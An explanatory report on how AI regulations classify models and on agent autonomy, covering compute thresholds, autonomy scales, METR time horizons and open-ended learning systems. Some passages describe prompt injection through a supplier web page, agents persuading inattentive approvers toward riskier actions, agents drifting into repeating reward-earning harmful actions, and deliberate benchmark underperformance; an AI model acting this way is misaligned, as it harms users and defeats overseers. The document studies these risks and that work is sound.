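SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A model trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about a trillion parameters to reach this threshold, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

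The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, if the developer had spent at least that much on such models in total. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and adopted the $500 million revenue test.

A developer's legal duties for the same model can therefore differ greatly from place to place. If a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, but the model is below California's compute threshold. If a start-up trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would be above both compute thresholds, but a start-up with almost no revenue would be exempt from California's heaviest duties.

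A revenue test protects small companies from paperwork they can't afford. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as capable if its developer earns little. Investors can also pay for a very large training run years before the company has much revenue. Still, few companies without large revenues can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the revenue and compute tests will often cover the same developers.

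### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Compute is easy to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't run benchmarks until the model exists. Regulators can check the figure against hardware records, and a small company can calculate it in minutes. A low compute figure is also harder to fake than a weak test result. In its 2025 consultation, the European Commission called compute an imperfect proxy but the best available for legal certainty, because benchmarks were still too immature.

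Compute predicts capability least well when developers use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's developer counts only the compute used for its own training and, for the systemic-risk threshold, the compute used to generate any private data. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore gain abilities from a model trained with far more compute while staying well below the threshold.

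Two models that Burden and colleagues scored for generality show how large the effect can be. LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so its training would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 14 billion parameters, so even training on 36 trillion tokens, the largest amount in the Commission's examples, would take only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model got the higher generality score, though a ranking by compute alone would put it below the larger one. The larger model may well know more facts.

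To close this gap, the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability more gradually. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026. A fixed threshold between those two figures would cover the first model and miss the second, although both could do the same things.

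Another problem is that training compute leaves out computation at run time, and a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer before answering. With the Standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort, with the same training compute. Training compute also can't distinguish a chat assistant from an agent that runs on the same model.

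The requirement for language, images or video leaves another gap. A protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would probably fail the Commission's test for the same reason as the chess model. If it could do nothing else, it would not be general-purpose, so it could not fall into the systemic-risk category, however dangerous its designs were. Rules on how people use it might still apply, but the duties to test the model and report incidents would not.

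### Which way to move the threshold

Many people who think the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is out of date want to change the number rather than stop using compute as the measure. The Commission can do this without a new law. In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

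Progress has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026), the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating models individually. This is a setback for anyone worried about distilled models, because designation is the main way to cover a capable model below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold.

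The case for raising the threshold is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that only just passes 10²⁵ FLOP may be well behind them by now, and its developer could already argue on that basis that it doesn't belong in the class. A higher threshold would spare the developer and the regulator that process.

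Someone mainly concerned with misuse might want a lower compute threshold. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out, and training such a model takes less compute as algorithms improve. On this view, the threshold should fall accordingly. The two sides disagree about whether the law should cover only the few leading models or every model above a fixed level of danger, and better measurements of compute won't settle that.

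### Benchmark scores and numbers of users

A regulator could also measure capability directly. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score combining many existing benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Each test's weight is set by principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. The regulator would then choose a reference model and base the cut-off on it.

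Classifying models by their benchmark scores would cover a strong distilled model that used little compute, and could exempt a weak model that used a lot. But a model has to finish training before anyone can test it, so the developer would learn its legal class much later. Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against deliberate underperformance. They also recommend having a panel of experts oversee the choice of tests and updating the tests every six months, because a benchmark stops separating models once most of them get nearly full marks.

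Burden and colleagues' demand-level method could serve a similar purpose at the lower threshold, which concerns how broad a model is. The Commission says it may consider benchmarks for that threshold in future.

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another proposal, from a study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy for the Commission's research service. "Reach" is the number of people who interact directly with a model, whether through a chat assistant or another company's product. Developers would report it every month unless their model had only a few thousand users. A model with millions of users could come under additional oversight.

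The reasoning is that an ordinary model can do widespread harm if enough people rely on it. Slightly biased answers about an election may matter little if a chat assistant has a thousand users, but a great deal if it has fifty million. The Act already lists reach among the criteria for designation, so the Commission could use it without changing the law. The drawbacks, according to the study, are that more companies would come under regulation and officials would need expertise in social effects such as misinformation.

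The number of users is a poor measure of dangers that a single user could cause. A model that could design a pathogen might have only a few dozen customers, all laboratories, and would look harmless by this measure. Reach would therefore work better alongside a capability test than as a replacement for one.

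## Levels of autonomy from tool to agent

Whether a language model works as a chat assistant or as a task agent depends on the software around it.

### How a chat model becomes an agent

To turn a language model into an agent, a developer writes a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it picks. If a user asks for a spreadsheet comparing three suppliers' prices, the agent works roughly like this:

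1. The program gives the model the goal, a list of tools (such as a browser and a spreadsheet editor) and any notes from earlier work.
2. The model picks an action, such as opening the first supplier's price page.
3. The program checks the agent's permissions, then either carries out the action or asks the user.
4. The program adds the result, here the text of the page, to the model's input.
5. The model picks the next action, and the loop continues until a stopping rule ends it. The rule may be that the model reports it has finished, or that the agent has reached a spending limit.

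Each level of autonomy makes new failures possible. A chat assistant that misunderstands a request produces one bad reply, which the user can correct. An agent that misunderstands its goal may spend an hour comparing list prices when the user wanted prices including delivery.

The loop lets mistakes build up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error, it has about a 60% chance of finishing a 50-step task without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, the chance is 8%. Real agents do fix some of their errors, but they can also get stuck repeating themselves. Lassiter and Bent describe a measure of this:

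loop rate = 1 − (distinct actions or states / total steps)

An agent that takes 20 steps but only five distinct actions has a loop rate of 75%.

When a model can use tools, errors in its text can lead to wrong actions. An agent may also call a tool that doesn't exist or make up a tool's result, which researchers call tool hallucination. Because the agent reads outside material, an attacker can hide instructions in it, which is known as prompt injection. For example, a supplier's web page might contain an instruction to send the user's bank details to a stranger, and the model may not distinguish that text from the user's request.

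Memory makes errors last. If an agent saves a wrong price in its notes, it will use that price again tomorrow. Over a long run, its behaviour or aims can also move gradually away from the original ones. Lassiter and Bent call this drift.

Permissions that are too broad let an agent delete files or spend money when it only needed to read a page, while overly narrow ones make it stall. The stopping rule can also halt the agent too early or too late, and even a sensible halt may come at a bad moment. Lassiter and Bent describe an agent that handles returned goods by confirming receipt, restocking the item and refunding the customer. If it pays the refund first and someone then halts it, the shop may have refunded an item that never arrived.

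### Six levels based on the AI's role

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from the performance levels in their grid. They describe six levels of autonomy, which differ in how a person and an AI divide the work, and give examples of the risks each level introduces.

| Level | Division of work | Example | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
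| 1: Tool | The person controls the task, and the AI does routine parts | Grammar checker | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does a substantial part, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Too much trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training against a chess program | Treating the AI as human; rapid social change |
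| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | AI-led scientific discovery | Widespread boredom and loss of purpose; mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | Autonomous personal assistant | Misaligned goals; concentration of power |

Radicalisation appears at Level 2 because that level includes recommendation systems that choose most of what a person watches.

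Morris and colleagues also estimate how capable an AI must be before people are likely to use it successfully at each level. They think an Emerging AGI, such as the 2023 ChatGPT, is enough for Level 2, but Level 5 probably requires Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels, but people may still choose a lower one, as when a teacher wants Level 0 for an exam.

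Their Level 5 assumes good behaviour as well as independence. An agent at this level does what people want without constant oversight and consults them when it should. An unreliable agent left to run alone has just as little supervision but doesn't meet this description.

### Five levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. The paper illustrates every level with an agent that has the same model, tools and computer, and whose user asks for help understanding generative AI's effect on the US economy.

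| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan or takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for the user's views | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes |
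| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the activity log or uses an emergency off-switch |

Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for the AI, with the person staying in charge, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user, with the agent doing most of the work.

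Applying both sets of definitions to the five example systems gives roughly these levels:

| Example system | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription tool | 1: Tool | Not an agent |
| Voice assistant | 1: Tool | Closest to 1: Operator |
| Chat assistant | 2: Consultant | 1: Operator |
| Task agent with tools | 3 to 5, depending on its settings | 2 to 5, depending on its settings |
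| Open-ended learning agent | 5 if it is reliable enough | 4 or 5, depending on whether it ever has to ask |

The task agent covers several levels because its developer or user decides how often it asks for help.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues argue from this that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Even a weak agent can have a lot of autonomy if its task is simple. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day without supervision. An agent with a browser, email and a code editor has much more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps asking for feedback.

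In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil turn this distinction into a procedure for companies. They rate each system twice.

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what the company allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | Does one small task each time a person calls it |
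| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Gives advice, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo actions or other safeguards |
| 4 | Works out and completes a long series of steps from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Runs and adapts a whole operation | Makes decisions alone under policies that people set in advance |

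The capability rating sets the highest permission the company may consider. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that permission is acceptable and lower the permission until it is. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the system.

One of ExxonMobil's systems can find a gap in data from drilling sensors, work out the cause and start a repair, which makes it C4. The company allows it only A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. Each of the system's component agents also reasons for only three or four steps at a time, since language models become less reliable over longer chains.

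Another system helps engineers with about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is C3 but has only A2 permission, so it gives advice and people act on it. A wrong equipment size is hard to correct once the equipment is down a well, and the engineers have no independent record to check the system's conclusions against. ExxonMobil therefore gives more autonomy to the system whose mistakes are easier to detect and reverse.

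The procedure works less well for simple systems. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their cap rules this out. The calculator agent that runs all day would probably be C1, so it could have only A1 permission and a person would have to start every calculation. The paper also gives no accident or error rates, so it is unknown how much holding the two systems back improves safety.

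### An agent that needs approval for every action

Suppose an agent can handle a company's purchasing by finding suppliers, negotiating by email and placing orders, but the company requires a buyer to approve every action. On Zheng and colleagues' scales, the agent would be C4 for capability and A3 for permission. It is harder to place on Feng and colleagues' scale because it does all the planning, as at Level 4, but can't take any step without the user, as at Level 1.

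The approval rule lets the buyer stop a bad order before the company pays for it. But the buyer sees one action at a time and may not notice when three orders, each below the spending limit, exceed it together. A hidden instruction in a supplier's web page may also affect the explanation the agent gives when it asks for approval.

The rule doesn't change what the agent is capable of. Anyone who turns the rule off, including a thief who copies the software, has an agent that can buy things unsupervised. Safety testers therefore need to evaluate the agent both with and without the rule.

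Approval also takes time. If a purchase needs 60 actions and the buyer spends 30 seconds approving each, the approvals take half an hour. With four agents making purchases at once, they take two hours. The buyer will be tempted to click "approve" without reading, and the company will be tempted to require approval only for orders and payments. Limiting approvals this way is a reasonable compromise, but the agent then has to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues say may be hard to do reliably. They also ask how developers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", and warn that an agent with bad aims could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They leave these questions open and don't measure how often people approve without reading.

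OpenAI's internal figures give indirect evidence that close supervision is becoming harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and nobody can read every step that four fast agents take. The work still needs checking, because apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take a lot of human work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

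Commercial pressure doesn't always favour autonomy. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please!, argues that a new autonomy record won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A company has a stronger reason to keep a person in charge if it would have to pay for a mistake, such as a damaged oil well, than if its customers would bear the loss. How much autonomy to give each system is therefore a design choice, but that choice is easier to stick to when the people who make it also bear the losses from errors.

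### Autonomy certificates

An outside check could make it harder for a developer to raise an agent's autonomy quietly. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the maximum level at which an agent operates, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. A government agency, nonprofit or company would then run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

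Evaluators would find an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". They choose a success rate and first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches that rate, it is at Level 5. If not, they repeat the tasks with a person who can approve or reject actions, as at Level 4, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the chosen rate.

This test partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. An agent that never asks for permission but is bad at its job would fail the unassisted run and get a lower autonomy level, even though nothing in its design makes it wait for a person. A certificate based only on that result would understate the danger, so evaluators would also need to check what the agent does when nobody answers.

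A certified agent's risk still has to be judged separately. Feng and colleagues point out that a Level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent that earns money without approval.

### How long a task an agent can complete

Before giving an agent more freedom, a user needs to know how often it succeeds without help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates this from how long tasks take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. METR predicts that a model with a 50% horizon of two hours will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

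METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it is not the time an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work.

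| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 | Not given here |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | About 16 hours or more | About 4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week | Not given here |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show its limit. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable, which affects the Mythos figure too.

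In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations to include much longer tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes third-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Faisal also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) later estimated 89 days since 2024. All three estimates indicate rapid growth, but they cover different periods and sets of tasks.

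The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters for unsupervised work. For Opus 4.5, the curve through the two published points gives a 90% horizon of about seven minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, since METR says that very high success rates are hard to measure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly objects to the headline figures, arguing that users cannot judge reliability from a 50% success rate.

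An agent with an even chance of success can still be useful if its results are easy to check, because the user can run it again. But retries don't help with tasks the agent always fails. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. However many times a user reran it, it would complete only about two-thirds of those tasks.

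METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other agents and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. An agent can try again after breaking a test program, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer. METR's human testers also didn't know the projects, so they probably took longer than an experienced employee would, which makes the horizons look longer.

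Data from AI companies show much lower success on real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the estimate is 35%. Success rates vary by task, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate rather than from better models.

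In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which also gives the 80% figure for Mythos, Naam uses such data to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Even if his estimates are off by several times, they differ greatly from METR's results. A week-long horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't justify leaving an agent alone for a week's worth of ordinary work.

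Agents are also weaker on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether powerful AI could remain a tool

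If agents are harder to control than tools, developers could try to build very capable AI that never acts by itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which finds a route better than most people can but leaves the driving to them. Agents and tools both work out which action would best achieve an aim, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool explains the result, with alternatives and likely consequences, and leaves the decision to a person. Karnofsky thought that even an extremely intelligent AI might work as a tool, and that such a tool could help people study the dangers before they built an agent.

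The comparison is weaker for complicated plans. A driver can see that a route goes to the wrong town, but a user may not be able to spot the flaw in a thousand-step plan for a new drug. The tool also has to select which consequences to mention, and may leave out the one the user cares about most.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, objected on different grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that people slow a system down, so a company that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't, as in high-speed share trading. He also argued that agents become more intelligent because they can choose their actions while learning. They can run an experiment, request the data they need or spend longer on a difficult calculation, while a passive tool can learn only from the data it is given. If he is right, AI kept as a tool will be slower and less capable, and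 competition will push developers towards agents.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether very capable AI had to be a single agent with broad, lasting goals. He expected many separate services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI could improve quickly without any system pursuing its own long-term goal. Some services might be agents, but with limited tasks, time and resources. Drexler and his critics disagree mainly about whether people can coordinate such services well enough or will want a single agent to do it for them.

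Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a non-agentic system called "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part develops theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both include estimates of uncertainty in their output. The system has no goals in the world, so in principle it has no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off. It could help scientists or act as a guardrail for another agent. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that the agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high.

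A question-answering system can still become part of an agent. A programmer could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action and report the result back, which is the same loop that turns a chat assistant into an agent. The safety of the design therefore depends on who controls access to the system as well as on how its developers train it.

The spread of agents since 2012 supports Gwern's economic argument. Companies with successful chat assistants went on to build agents, and OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily. His argument about learning has some support too. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics. But language models acquired much of their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had written, which doesn't require them to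 act.

Drexler's picture also fits part of the evidence. ExxonMobil's two systems consist of agents with narrow jobs, and people still direct most AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), when METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, staff said AI mainly assisted research rather than contributing fully autonomously. However, there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

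Companies chose to build agents while facing competition and with products to sell, so the popularity of agents doesn't show that a non-agentic system would be less capable. To test Bengio's proposal fairly, researchers would have to train such a system with resources similar to those behind the leading agents, then compare it with those agents on the same scientific questions. Even if it did as well, Gwern's economic argument would remain, because the system's owners could make money by connecting it to tools and letting it act.

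## Systems told to learn from the internet without a fixed end

How independently an agent works also depends on its instructions. "Transcribe this recording", "find the answer to this question online" and "learn all you can about this subject online" leave progressively more decisions to the system.

| | Transcribe this recording | Find the answer online | Learn all you can online |
|---|---|---|---|
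| Who decides when to stop | The developer, who makes the tool stop at the end of the recording | The agent, when it judges that it has an answer | Nobody, unless a person sets a limit |
| Who chooses the subgoals | Nobody, because the task has none | The agent, but they all serve the user's question | The agent, which also decides what is worth asking |
| Who checks the result | Anyone who has the recording | The user, by opening the source | Mostly the agent, because there is no finished result |

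A user who asks an agent how long queen honeybees live can check the answer against its source. If the user instead tells the agent to learn all it can about honeybees, there is no single answer to check. The agent might read about pesticides, then the chemistry of pesticides, then the companies that make them. Each step follows sensibly from the last, but after a few hours the agent may be reading about things the user doesn't care about.

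The user can take back some of these decisions. Asking for a ten-page report by Friday sets a finishing point and provides something to check, though the agent still chooses most of the contents. A time or spending limit alone helps less, because it stops the agent without showing whether it learned anything useful.

### Four kinds of learning

"Learning" can refer to four different changes in an agent built on a language model.

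| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading pages during a task | The text in the model's input | Until the run ends or the program drops the text | Start a new run |
| Saving notes to memory | Files that the agent can search later | Until someone deletes them | Delete the note and any later notes based on it |
| Updating the model's weights | The numbers inside the model | For as long as people use that version of the model | Restore a saved copy; removing a single lesson is much harder |
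| Rewriting the system's code | The program around the model, including its tools | For as long as people use that version of the program | Restore an earlier version |

An agent that browses the web usually does only the first two. Reading a thousand pages doesn't change its model, so without notes it would start the next run with no record of them. The remedies in the last column restore only the agent, so deleting its notes won't take back an email it has already sent to a stranger.

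Lasting changes can make an agent less safe even if nobody attacks it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and save the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its input, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights had not changed, so deleting the saved strategies should restore the original behaviour, but a user would first have to notice the problem.

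The team also gave leading models 40 invented cases, each listing past actions and the feedback they earned. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback even though it now harmed the customer or the business. For example, a customer service agent may start offering refunds that nobody requested because earlier refunds earned good ratings. The researchers wrote the cases to test for this weakness, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal use.

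Updating the weights had similar effects. Models that trained on tasks they generated themselves became less safe on the team's tests, and in a longer experiment, safety declined further as training continued. One agent that operated a computer had avoided phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, but clicked on them after training itself. Restoring the old weights would bring back the caution but lose the new skills.

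The results for tools matter most for an agent that learns from the internet. Agents that wrote and reused their own tools introduced possible security weaknesses in over 76% of cases. When agents searched online for ready-made tools, they failed to recognise and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

### The definition of open-endedness

Researchers call a system open-ended if its output keeps being new, which is different from having an open-ended goal. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer looks at the first t items and tries to predict a later one, item T. If L(t, T) is the observer's expected error, the two conditions are:

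Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a T′ after T such that L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later. Learnability means that seeing more of the earlier items always makes a later one easier to predict.

Suppose an agent publishes a report on honeybees every day, and a beekeeper tries to predict what each one will contain. After she has read ten reports, her error is 4 for report 11 and 7 for report 30, so the later report is more novel to her. After she has read 29, her error for report 30 falls to 3, so she has learned from the reports in between. The agent is open-ended for her only if later reports continue to be harder to predict and reading more of them continues to improve her predictions.

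Hughes and colleagues use a television showing random noise to explain why a system must meet both conditions. A viewer soon learns the overall pattern of the noise and then has nothing new to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, the viewer keeps being surprised, but the earlier kinds don't help predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A person reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles may find them novel and learnable until she starts to forget the earlier articles she needs to understand the later ones. On a narrow subject, the novelty ends once she has understood every article. An agent that only summarises existing pages about honeybees would also run out of new material, however long its user let it run. To remain open-ended, it would have to keep discovering things, for instance by experiment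 or reasoning.

A system with a fixed goal can therefore be open-ended. AlphaGo's goal is to win at Go, but Hughes and colleagues count its training as open-ended because successive versions kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that people could learn from. Conversely, an agent that endlessly rewrites the same notes doesn't meet the definition, even though its goal is open-ended.

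No experiment can confirm that novelty will continue forever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended over a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of task variations in a simulated world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month.

They argue that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, because developers had trained them on fixed datasets. An observer who fully understood the data would eventually stop being surprised by the model. No person could understand that much text, so a model may still seem endlessly novel to its users. The researchers accept that regular retraining and new material in a model's input weaken their argument.

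They also claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, because people make discoveries by forming ideas, testing them and building on the results, and few written records capture that whole process. If they are right, developers who want superhuman AI will have a strong reason to build systems that keep exploring. However, the definition of open-endedness doesn't distinguish useful discoveries from harmful ones, so a system that kept inventing new poisons could meet both conditions.

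### Systems that learned without a fixed end

Several real systems have had some of the properties of an open-ended learning agent.

| System | Source of material | Who chose the subgoals | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL (2010) | Web pages | Its designers | Facts and rules for finding more |
| Tay (2016) | Conversations on social media | Its designers and the people talking to it | Some of what it learned from users |
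| Voyager (2023) | The game Minecraft | The system | A library of skills |
| Research agents that browse | Web pages | The system, within the user's question | Usually only the report |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Results of coding tests | The system, within a fixed search procedure | Its own rewritten code |

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, is the closest early example. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a program meant to run forever, collect facts from the web each day and become better at reading. NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. It looked for phrases that often appeared around the examples, such as "mayor of X" for cities, and used those phrases to find more examples,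 which it then used to find more phrases.

Two of NELL's four components estimated their confidence in a possible fact with a simple formula:

confidence = 1 − 0.5^c

For the component that read ordinary sentences, c was the number of accepted phrases that supported the fact. Three phrases gave a confidence of 87.5% and four gave about 94%. NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a confidence above 90% or if several components proposed it, as long as it didn't conflict with what NELL had already accepted. A false claim supported by four phrases could therefore be accepted as easily as a true one.

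After 67 days, NELL had accepted 242,453 facts. The team checked samples and estimated that 74% were correct, with accuracy falling from 90% in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. This version never removed an accepted fact, and it retrained itself on its mistakes as well as its correct facts. Later versions could remove facts, and visitors to NELL's website helped by reporting errors. Even so, NELL came to label phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in sport with high confidence.

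NELL had a task with no natural end and kept what it learned, but it could not decide what was worth learning. It kept searching for new countries long after finding nearly all of them. It could search the web and read pages, but it could not send messages or change anything outside its own files.

Tay showed what can happen when people know that a system is learning from them. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 to learn from conversations, and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Some of the worst posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so they weren't necessarily the result of learning. Tay fit the full description of an open-ended learning agent much less closely than NELL did, since it didn't research anything or set itself subgoals.

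Voyager did set its own subgoals. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, connected GPT-4 to Minecraft, a game with no required ending, and gave it the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. It repeated four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposed a task that suited Voyager's current situation and skills, such as making a stone shovel.
2. GPT-4 wrote a program to do the task, ran it in the game and corrected it using the game's error messages.
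3. A separate copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded.
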